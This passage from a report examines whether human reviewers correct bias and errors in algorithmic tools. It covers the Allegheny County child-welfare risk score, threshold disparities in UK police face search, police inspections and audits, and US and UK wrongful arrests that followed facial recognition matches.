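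Workers also overrode high risk scores. One family received the maximum score of 20, partly because it had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The child was already in custody, so the worker saw no use in investigating the home. Another worker described a family that the county had recently investigated and found to provide adequate care. When an anonymous caller repeated the complaint, the tool still rated the family as high risk.

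Nine of the 13 staff thought that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services. The county's data include a poorer family's visits to a public clinic but not the private therapy that another family pays for. Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, so a worker who gives less weight to this contact will tend to reduce the racial gap even without thinking about race. GroupLens (2022), a research lab involved in the study, describes a worker who considered a parent's prison sentence from ten years earlier irrelevant to the parent's current situation.

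Five workers said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported to the county. One had a case of a white 15-year-old who needed nine root canals after five years without dental care, and believed the dentist had not reported the boy because he was white. Others said they never looked at a family's race.

In theory, a reviewer needs this kind of private information, and these workers also had the authority to use it. But the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed staff the figures on racial disparity before asking how they made fair decisions. People asked to explain a flattering statistic may give a tidier account than they would have given at the time.

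### The dispute over who reduced the gap

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) give the tool more of the credit. They call Cheng and colleagues' comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They instead studied how the tool changed workers' decisions, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019.

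Before it adopted the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterward, the gap fell by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points, or 65%, among the reports with the highest scores. Most of these high-scoring reports went to investigation by default, so the gap shrank most where the county had most restricted its workers' discretion.

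This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' main finding. The workers' decisions were less unequal than decisions based on the score alone would have been, and the score may also have made the workers' decisions less unequal than before. The Dane County bail trial also made these two comparisons separately. Combining the score with workers' judgment may have worked in Allegheny County because the default limited inconsistent decisions about the riskiest cases, while workers could still use what they heard on the phone. Rittenhouse and colleagues did find that racial gaps varied less from worker to worker after the county introduced the tool.

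The researchers compared the periods before and after the change, so another change at the same time could have affected the result, although they found no sign of an earlier trend that would explain it. The overall gap later widened again, but the improvement among high-risk reports lasted. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool for the county. The researchers don't deny that unjustified disparities remained.

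Their figures on errors are less even than those on investigations. They count a missed case when the county does not investigate a report but a child from it enters foster care within six months:

| Missed cases as a share of all reports | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Involving a Black child | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Involving only white children | 1.50% | 1.17% |
| Difference | 1.52 points | 1.53 points |
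| Ratio | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The county missed fewer cases in both groups, but the difference between the groups did not shrink and the ratio grew. Unnecessary investigations, which the researchers defined as those that confirmed no allegation, fell by 18% in both groups.

Critics object to how the gap narrowed. An earlier evaluation for the county found that it had opened more cases on white children, while investigations of Black children had declined only slightly. NCCPR (2019), a campaign group that opposes what it sees as excessive intervention in families, argued that the county was merely accusing more white parents. Rittenhouse and colleagues' results also suggest that the tool brought more high-risk white families into the system. This corrected an earlier failure if those children were in danger, but if they weren't, the county made its treatment of families more equal by harming more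 of them. Comparing investigation rates can't show which of these happened.

A randomised experiment offers some evidence that a risk score can reduce workers' own bias. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child protection workers in another place access to a score for some reports but not others. Access reduced the racial gap in investigations of children with low scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score may have prompted workers to compare a low-risk Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Random assignment makes it easier to attribute the change to the score, but only 4% of the children in that system were Black, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. The experiment also does not show whether people can correct a model.

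### When nobody knows whether an override was right

All of these studies except the hospital one have the selective labels problem, and they lack the random assignment that helped the Dane County researchers get around it. If judges override recommendations for release and 60 defendants stay in jail as a result, anywhere from 0 to 60 of those overrides could have been justified, because no one can observe what the defendants would have done if released.

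In child welfare, the decision whether to investigate a family can also change the outcome used to judge that decision. Investigating makes foster care placement more likely, because only the county can place a child, while not investigating makes another report more likely. One worker in Cheng and colleagues' study described divorced parents who had reported each other three times without any allegation being confirmed. Another report against such a family would count as evidence that the worker should have investigated the first time, whereas a decision not to investigate would appear correct if neglect occurred but nobody reported it.

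These problems make claims about accuracy unreliable. Cheng and colleagues first found that the score alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, compared with 46.5% for the workers. With the corrected data, the workers were right more often, at 50.4% compared with 48.4% for the score. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. The workers also told the researchers that they were trying to judge a child's immediate safety, which neither a placement nor a repeat report measures well.

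Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes by comparing decision-makers who see similar cases. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) did this in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, which studies New York City courts, where defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge's defendants should therefore pose about the same average risk, even though some judges release far more of them.

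Suppose that judges who release 80% of Black defendants find that 16% of those released break the rules, and judges who release 90% find that 18% do. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives an average risk of 20%, or about 20 of every 100 Black defendants. If a judge releases 80 of those 100, about 13 break the rules, which leaves about 7 among the 20 in jail who would have done so if released. The other 13 people in jail would not have broken the rules. Repeating the calculation for white defendants shows whether judges needlessly jail one group more often than the other.

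Arnold and colleagues concluded that about two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants reflected unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct. They studied judges' decisions in general, not overrides of a score, but researchers could apply the same method to overrides. The method requires some very lenient judges, because without them researchers have to extrapolate far beyond the data.

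Rittenhouse and colleagues tried a similar approach in Allegheny County, but the county did not appear to assign reports to workers at random, so they could only estimate a range. They estimated the unjustified racial gap in investigations at 8.8% to 10.4% before the county adopted the tool and 6.2% to 7.2% afterwards. Assigning reports randomly among the workers on duty would have allowed a more precise estimate without changing how workers handled calls.

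Obermeyer and colleagues avoided most of this difficulty because the hospital recorded blood tests, blood pressure and diagnoses for patients whether or not they joined the programme, so the researchers could see which of the patients passed over by doctors had been ill. However, the records may miss illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. If that was more common among Black patients, their true need was greater than the study found, and the doctors corrected even less of the bias than the table suggests.

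## Inspections and audits of police facial recognition

Police forces have no equivalent of those blood tests to show whether an operator was right to reject a face, so most of the evidence on police reviewers comes from laboratories that test the software and officials who inspect how officers use it.

### The national face search at five thresholds

In December 2025 the Home Office published the National Physical Laboratory's evaluation of the search software in the Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 actors, extras and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all of them real custody photographs. In 3,914 of the searches, the person in the probe image was not in the database, so any face the software returned was wrong. The table gives the share of these searches that returned at least one face scoring above the threshold, the minimum similarity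 score for a candidate:

| Person in the probe image | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
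| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These are false positive rates per search, not per person in the database. The groups describe the unknown person in the probe image, but the person harmed by a false match usually belongs to the same group.

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the difference between the false positive rates for Black and white women from 57 percentage points to 10, but raises the ratio from about 5 to about 100. The second ratio is very imprecise because the rate for white women appears to rest on a single false positive, and the 95% confidence interval for Black women runs from roughly 5% to 15%. Even the best software has some disparity of this kind. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, cites a finding that the top system in March 2025 produced 358 false positives for West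 African women over 65 for every one for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Those are two extreme groups, so the ratio is a poor guide to the disparity between a typical pair.

A stricter threshold also loses correct matches. When the person was in the database, the software found them in 99.8% of searches at a threshold of 0.70, 97.4% at 0.85 and 91.9% at 0.90. At 0.90 it missed 13% of Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. Operators cannot correct these misses because they never see the correct match. The software would probably miss more people in real investigations, because the test photographs were mostly sharp and stills from shop cameras are often blurry.

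According to the Home Office, the search at its operational setting returns the right person more than 99% of the time if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of 0.80 or lower come close to that rate, and those are the thresholds with large disparities.

The Home Office responded that a trained user and an investigating officer must visually assess every potential match, and that the police were confident their training and procedures protected the public from the bias. Police leaders also reissued the training and guidance. But the laboratory had tested only the software, so its results don't show whether the training and procedures provide this protection.

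The claim requires operators to be very accurate. At a threshold of 0.70, if operators correctly rejected the results of 80% of the false positive searches for white women, about 3% of searches would still end in a false match. To reach the same figure for Black women, they would have to reject 96%. In the Australian passport test, where similar software supplied the faces, experienced officers answered correctly less than half the time.

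### A stricter threshold, briefly

In December 2025 the Guardian and Liberty Investigates, a journalism organisation, reported on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces. According to the report, police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold for potential matches. This safeguard did not depend on the operators, and it greatly reduced the bias. It also reduced the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

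At 25,000 searches a month, this means the number returning faces to check fell from 14,000 to 3,500. Reversing the decision therefore gave operators results from four times as many searches to examine. Some of the extra 10,500 searches would have returned the right person, which is why forces objected to the original decision. But the extra candidates also resembled the probe image least, and the laboratory's results suggest that the wrong ones were disproportionately women and Black and Asian people.

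The forces gave up a reduction in bias that they could demonstrate and relied instead on a human check whose effect on bias nobody had tested. Their choice would be easier to defend if they had measured how many false matches their operators reject.

Outside overseers could not object at the time. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO complained that it had learned of the bias only the previous week, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The APCC (2025), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces in England and Wales, said in a statement by its leads on forensics, race and data that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards. The commissioners knew of nobody harmed by the bias, but attributed this more to luck than to design.

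The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it says forces can use at settings with no significant demographic variation. This should help, though a finding of "no significant variation" does not rule out a real difference. At a threshold of 0.85, the old software returned a wrong face in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for white women, yet the laboratory judged the variation between groups not statistically significant. A test with 401 volunteers cannot reliably detect a difference of that size.

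### What the police inspectorate found

The Home Office also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, to look at how officers use the search. The inspectors reported in November 2026. According to CaraComp, they counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match.

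That is about 216,000 searches that returned a face for someone to check. The 74% may not cover exactly the same searches as the earlier 56% and 14%, but it is not evidence that forces have returned to a strict threshold. It also does not mean that three quarters of searches identified someone. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's review counted 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches, or 2%.

*UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage by the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that inspectors found some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence rather than evidence, or that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew the rule but did not always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate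 action.

These findings contradict an important part of the Home Office's claim. The investigating officer is the only reviewer who routinely looks for evidence beyond the two faces. An investigator who thinks the result is already evidence has no reason to check an alibi. The final decision then rests on the operator's comparison, the check most likely to repeat the software's mistakes.

It is harder to say how common the problem is, because "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" could mean one in fifty or one in three. The inspectors' findings also do not establish that officers are more careless about any particular group. But the harm can be unequal even if officers catch the same share of errors in every group, because the ratio of errors between groups then stays the same.

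The inspectors also found that users had made mistakes at the start of the process by submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The National Physical Laboratory encountered the second problem in its own test, where a small extra face in the background of a photograph could cause a false recognition. Its staff reviewed 28 probe images whose results looked anomalous and marked the eye positions by hand where necessary. A busy police operator may not notice that the software has searched for the wrong person.

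Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which leaves the people in them at risk of a false match. If a force has wrongly arrested, or released without charge, a disproportionate number of people from one group, keeping their photographs adds to that group's risk, and careful face comparison does not change who is in the database.

Pete Fussey of the University of Southampton, a former police adviser on facial recognition, pointed out after the inspection that the law already requires meaningful human scrutiny. But the pressure on reviewers is likely to grow. In 2025 the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches, and recommended that they check each investigation's images against the available databases before closing it (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*, 2025). More searches could solve more crimes,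 but if operators catch the same share of false matches, doubling the searches doubles the number they miss. That share could fall if forces don't also hire more operators.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO has also audited individual forces, starting with South Wales Police and Gwent Police. The ICO (2025) published the results in August 2025, over three months before anyone told it about the bias in the national search. An auditor who does not know about a bias can check that a force has a review procedure, but is unlikely to ask whether the procedure corrects that bias.

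By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and published a report on what it expects of police. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that the audits found mixed compliance. Emily Keaney, an ICO deputy commissioner, said there was some good practice but forces still needed to make significant improvements. Compliance was higher for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

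This is perhaps surprising, since an operator at a desk has far more time than an officer in the street. But police plan live deployments in advance and carry them out in public, where journalists and campaigners often watch. Desk searches attract no such attention, and hundreds take place every day, so an operator may have time to check a result without anyone supervising the check.

The audits measure compliance with data protection law, not whether officers make correct decisions. A force could keep excellent records even if its reviewers accepted every false match, though those records would allow someone to discover the problem.

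The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) explains that Essex Police paused its live deployments before the ICO's audit, after identifying potential risks of inaccuracy and bias. The force could have kept the cameras running and reminded officers to check each alert carefully, which is roughly what police leaders did with the national search. Pausing means fewer arrests, but while the cameras are off, no innocent passer-by depends on an officer's judgement of an alert.

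### London's live cameras in 2019 and now

The best published evidence on officers' response to live alerts is old. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, then both at the University of Essex, observed six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trial deployments for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They could watch what happened after each alert, including those that officers rejected:

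| Outcome | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers accepted the match but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |
| Total | 42 |

Of the 22 people officers stopped, 14 were the wrong person. Officers caught at most 53% of the false alerts (16 of 30). This assumes that every alert they rejected was false and that the four people lost in the crowd were all correct matches. If those four were also false matches, the figure would be 47% (16 of 34).

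Fussey and Murray thought officers presumed they should intervene once the software raised an alert. With only 42 alerts, they could not compare how officers treated different ethnic groups.

The software has improved greatly since then. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police's live systems produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, and the force made 962 arrests, according to POST. Even if officers had acted on all ten false alerts, they would have approached fewer wrong people in a year than they stopped in those six trials. The algorithm and its settings contributed much more to this improvement than the officers did. A 2023 National Physical Laboratory test found that, at thresholds of 0.6 or above, the force's system had a very low false positive rate, with no statistically significant variation by race, age or gender. Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which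 had earlier criticised police use of the technology, called this a substantial improvement.

Other live systems have had similar results. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* summarizes the laboratory's test of another company's product. It reports no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds it considered for police use, but does not say whether this was also true at the lowest. As with the national search, a force can lose much of the benefit by choosing a lower threshold.

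Police often express the remaining errors as a share of all the faces scanned. The Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned more than three million faces in 2024–25, so ten false alerts were about 0.0003% of faces scanned, but 0.5% of alerts. The first figure is more relevant to a passer-by wondering about the chance of a mistaken alert, and the second to an officer deciding whether to believe one. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, made 122 arrests and reported nine incorrect alerts, but Civil Liberties Australia objected to how they calculated the error rate, according to Bot Mutiny.

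The Metropolitan Police reported one false alert among almost half a million faces in the Croydon pilot. The force had not released the full evaluation when Statewatch wrote about the pilot, so outsiders could not check the figure.

Eight of the ten people whom the London cameras misidentified in 2024–25 were Black, according to the force's annual report. Whether this could be chance depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past. If half of them were Black, an unbiased system would produce at least eight Black false alerts out of ten about 5% of the time. If the share was about 13.5%, as in London's population, the probability is around four in a million. Neither assumption is safe, because police choose where to put the cameras and the crowd in one shopping street can differ greatly from the city as a whole. Counting passers-by by ethnicity would answer the question, but it would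 mean classifying millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

Ten errors are also far too few to judge the reviewers. Even with a perfect record of what officers did, comparing how often they caught errors by race would mean comparing eight Black people with two others.

### Biased errors and the choice of whom to search for

The makeup of a watchlist, like a biased algorithm, can cause a group to appear too often among false matches. Suppose a live system confuses people only with others of their own ethnic group, at the same low rate per comparison for every group. If the police put four times as many Black people on the watchlist, an innocent Black passer-by faces four times the risk of a false alert, because there are four times as many faces to be confused with. Correct alerts for Black people will also rise. An officer who checks faces carefully can reject the false alerts but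 has no grounds for rejecting the correct ones, even if the police chose the watchlist unfairly.

For retrospective searches, the National Physical Laboratory estimated how much depends on the probe images. It asked who would appear as the top candidate, wrongly, if the people in the probes had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people the police arrest. The first column below is calculated from the arrest numbers that the laboratory used:

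| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates, no threshold | Share of wrong top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| White women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |

White men are the largest group in every column because the police search for them most often. They make up 69% of the searches but only 29% of the wrong candidates at a threshold of 0.70, while Black women's share of the wrong candidates is about nine times their share of the searches. Counting only the wrong candidates could therefore mislead someone into thinking that the software was biased against white men. When the laboratory instead assumed equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women made up 37% of the wrong candidates. The laboratory concluded that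 the choice of probes can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

The threshold makes the relative imbalance worse but reduces wrong matches for everyone. Without a threshold, every search for a person who is not in the database returns a wrong candidate. A threshold of 0.70 cuts this to 13% of such searches for this mix of probes.

The real proportions will differ, because the test database contained equal numbers of custody photographs from all six groups. The national database reflects decades of arrests, and its mix of faces affects how close each group's nearest lookalikes are.

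Officers also use a phone app to identify people in the street, and they choose whose face to check. In 2025, ethnic minority people made up 24% of those South Wales Police selected for these checks but about 7% of the local population, according to figures reported by Bot Mutiny. Per head, they were about four times as likely as white people to have their face checked. The comparison is imperfect because the people officers meet on patrol may differ from the resident population. But officers choose whom to check before the software produces any output, so if that choice is biased, even perfect software and careful review of its results would not remove the disparity.

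### Why missing logs hide the catch rate

Forces often record too little to tell how well their own reviewers perform. The inspectors found that police did not always log their retrospective searches, according to CaraComp. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch warned that people could become suspects without realising why.

A police force that logs only the matches its operators accept cannot calculate what share of the software's false matches they catch. Suppose the force later discovers that 15 accepted matches were false. If the software had produced 100 false matches, the operators caught 85% of them, but if it had produced 20, they caught only 25%.

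Even 15 may be too low. An investigator who finds that the suspect was abroad may drop the lead without telling the operator or recording a false match. An error caught this way doesn't appear in the statistics. The errors most likely to stay on record are those that every reviewer missed and that led to an arrest and a complaint.

Counting rejected faces doesn't solve the problem. If the suspect is not in the database and the software returns 50 lookalikes, an operator who rejects 49 and accepts one has rejected 98% of the wrong faces. That sounds impressive, but the search has still produced a false suspect. A more useful measure is the share of such searches that end with no match at all. To calculate it for each group, a force would need to record:

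- every search, including those that led nowhere;
- the candidates the software returned and their scores;
- the decisions of the operator and the investigator, with the time and reason for each;
- who the person in the probe turned out to be, if anyone found out;
- the sex and ethnicity of the people whom the software and the reviewers selected.

The fourth item is the hardest to record, because many crimes remain unsolved. The last may require forces to collect or link sensitive data that they now avoid using. Forces could record the others with ordinary software.

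Faults in facial recognition systems can go unnoticed when nobody routinely checks the results, as happened in Scotland. A sizeable portion of Police Scotland's custody photographs were unusable in the national search, according to Computer Weekly's account of the Scottish review. The force said a software issue had saved the pictures at too small a size, and that further compression had made the problem worse. Operators would have seen an ordinary candidate list, with no sign that the right person was missing.

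## Case reports of failed human checks

Police logs seldom record how reviewers came to accept a false match. Lawyers in a lawsuit can sometimes find out by obtaining the search results and the warrant application and asking each officer what they knew. Early accounts are usually one-sided because a complaint contains the plaintiff's claims, which a court may take years to test.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

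On 30 August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using what looked like a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused and the man left. According to *Federal judge rules detective can be sued for jailing man* (Uniting Now, 2026), Ryan Kilmer, a local police detective, then ran a still from the bank's security camera through facial recognition software, which returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a man with a different name.

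The search results themselves gave the detective reason for doubt, because at least one was wrong unless both showed the same person. It is not clear why he settled on Osorio. Osorio alleges that he and the man at the bank had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair, with plainly different haircuts, head shapes and features. If so, the mismatch was easier to catch than those between the close lookalikes in the Australian passport test.

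Osorio also alleges that Kilmer did nothing further to confirm the match. A call to Osorio's employer might have been enough. The bank had refused the cheque and nobody was in danger, so there was little reason to hurry. Kilmer applied for an arrest warrant. In the criminal complaint, he wrote that he had used "investigatory tools" to identify the suspect and did not mention AI.

Several other people could then have stopped the case, but most of them had less to go on than the detective:

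| Who | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Detective | The bank still and two possible suspects | Chose Osorio |
| Judge asked for the warrant | A complaint that did not mention the software | Issued the warrant |
| Police in Florida | A warrant in Osorio's name | Arrested him on 9 January 2025 |
| Grand jury in Kentucky | Normally only the prosecution's evidence | Indicted him for forgery |
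| Prosecutors | Proof that he was at work in Nebraska | Dropped the charges on 7 May 2025 |

The police in Florida could check that they had the man named in the warrant, and they did. They had no reason to ask whether the warrant named the right man. Osorio spent 15 days in jail before his release on bond. The evidence that cleared him had existed since the day of the crime, but he had to produce it himself after his arrest. (Reports differ on some dates, and ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) puts the arrest in 2024.)

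According to the lawsuit, Florence's police department already had a policy that treated a match as a lead and did not allow officers to establish a suspect's identity from a match alone. The judge reviewing the warrant request could not tell whether Kilmer had followed this policy, because the complaint did not mention the software.

In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's claims for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He held that the US Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law, and Kilmer had argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation. According to Uniting Now, Meredith compared relying on an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that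 gives random answers.

At this stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether the conduct they describe would violate the law, so the ruling does not establish that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still win. The decision doesn't bind other courts or settle how much corroboration is enough.

The judge's comments on the warrant may matter more for human review. Meredith saw "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. A judge who knows a case began with a face search can ask what other evidence the police have. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

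### A 93% match in Jacksonville Beach

Robert Dillon, who worked as a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over a similar arrest. His allegations appear in the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026). The arrest followed an incident in November 2023, when a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been to the town.

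According to *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit*, investigators allegedly used a phone to photograph the security footage playing on a computer screen. A search of a Florida police database with these photographs returned Dillon as a "93% match".

The 93% score measures how similar two pictures are according to the software, but an officer could easily take it to mean a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. The database held over 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one in a million images of innocent people would score 93% or more against this probe image, about 39 such images would reach that score. Even if the culprit was also in the database and scored as highly, each of these 40 or so images would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of being the right one.

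Unlike the detective in Osorio's case, the lead investigator allegedly had evidence beyond the two faces. A search of a licence plate reader database indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county on the days around the incident. The suspect was supposedly a regular customer, which was unlikely to be true of Dillon, who lived 300 miles away. Dillon also denied the crime and had distinctive physical features that did not match the suspect's. His lawyers allege that the investigator deliberately left all of this out of the warrant application.

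A requirement to gather more evidence would not have helped if the investigator gathered it and then ignored it. The complaint presents this partly as automation bias, but an officer convinced of a suspect's guilt for any other reason might have done the same. A court would need to hear from the investigator to determine whether automation bias was the reason.

Responsibility was also spread across several agencies. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office ran the database, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched it for smaller forces, and Jacksonville Beach police investigated the crime. The database's training materials leave the decision about a match to the user. Jacksonville Beach's written policy calls results "strictly investigative leads", but according to the complaint it does not specify how to judge the quality of a probe image, what corroboration an officer needs, what to tell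 a judge, or whether a supervisor must review the application. This arrangement means each agency can assume that another has judged the match properly.

Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges after several months, but his mugshot stayed online long afterwards.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office has made wrongful arrests in its own investigations too. It had Jalil Richardson brought from Charlotte, North Carolina, over a car theft after an incorrect search result and a photo line-up. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes "Nick", a 38-year-old whose wrongful arrest cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter.

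Nick's case shows how a correction can fail to reach the people who need it. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but they failed to remove a police report. Anyone who found it could still take him for a suspect in a sex crime. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops*, adds that the deputy who arrested him is not on a list of unreliable officers. US prosecutors keep such lists to warn the defence about police witnesses, so the deputy's next suspect may never learn of Nick's case.

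### A line-up in Detroit

In the best-known early case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The state police had run a face from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned 243 photographs. The software ranked the photograph from Williams's expired driving licence ninth for similarity, so it was a human examiner who made him the suspect.

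A detective then put the licence photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She picked Williams, but she had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. The police treated her as a witness, although she was in effect one more person comparing the same two faces. Nobody checked where Williams had been that evening. He spent about 30 hours in custody. During his interview, he held the picture of the thief beside his own face to show that they were different men.

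The resemblance that misled the software can also mislead a witness who saw the crime. The police normally choose the other photographs in a line-up, called fillers, to resemble the suspect, so a suspect whom the software picked usually looks more like the culprit than the fillers do.

Suppose the police have a suspect with a 10% chance of being guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If witnesses would pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 10% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by six, from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a 40% chance. But if the suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses would pick 50% of the time even if innocent, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2, and the chance of guilt rises from 10% to about 12%. An officer who doesn't allow for this will think the pick strengthens the case much more than it does.

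The ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the US that followed incorrect facial recognition matches. In more than half, a witness looking at a set of photographs picked the person the software had wrongly matched. In others, such as those of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, an officer confirmed the match by eye.

Detroit's earlier policy changes did not prevent another wrongful arrest. In February 2023, more than two years after Williams's arrest became national news, the city's police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking based on a false facial recognition match and a photo line-up. She was eight months pregnant, but the victim had not mentioned that the carjacker was pregnant.

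Williams's lawsuit ended in a settlement in 2024. Detroit paid him $300,000 and accepted the rule, described earlier, that police need independent evidence before they hold a line-up. The police also agreed to train officers on the software's higher error rates for people of colour, and to audit cases since 2017 in which they had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. Indiana also prohibits arrests based only on a face search followed by a line-up. This is a better rule than calling a match a lead, because it specifies which evidence should not count as confirmation, so a supervisor can check whether a file contains anything else.

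### Suspects from hundreds of miles away

Osorio, Dillon and Richardson all lived far from the crimes. So did Randal Quran Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited, and Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident whom Maryland police wanted. This is partly due to the size of the databases, since a search of a whole state or country will find lookalikes, most of whom live far from the crime. Distance does not rule anybody out, because criminals travel, but it makes an alibi easy to check. Someone who was at work 700 miles away could not have left briefly to commit the crime.

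Angela Lipps's case shows how long a human check can take when nobody feels responsible for it. Police in Tennessee arrested Lipps, a grandmother, in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She stayed in custody until 24 December, when the case collapsed after her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee. Police in North Dakota later acknowledged "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI tools.

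Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how much independent corroboration took place between the search and the warrant. Lipps is suing for $10 million, according to 102.5 The Bone's *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton, England, over a burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. The Guardian reported that Thames Valley Police had run a retrospective search, which matched him with another man of South Asian heritage. Choudhury spent nearly ten hours in custody. When he saw the footage, he thought the burglar looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin and no facial hair. His photograph was in the police database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

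Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but said officers had made their own visual assessment after the match, which the force offered as evidence of independent judgement. But experiments on altered face judgements suggest a person who already knows the software's answer will accept a weaker resemblance, so an assessment after the match is not fully independent. The inspectorate later found the same dependence on search results in a small number of other cases.

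Better evidence may not help either once an officer believes the match. In Reno, Nevada, a casino's system mistook a truck driver for a man the casino had banned. The driver had identification in his own name, but the officer suspected it was fake and arrested him. Fingerprints later confirmed his identity. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, reports that the police department's liability depends on how it trained its officers. The Florence ruling is about officers who have no corroboration, but training would also have to address officers who have contrary evidence and explain it away.

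### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

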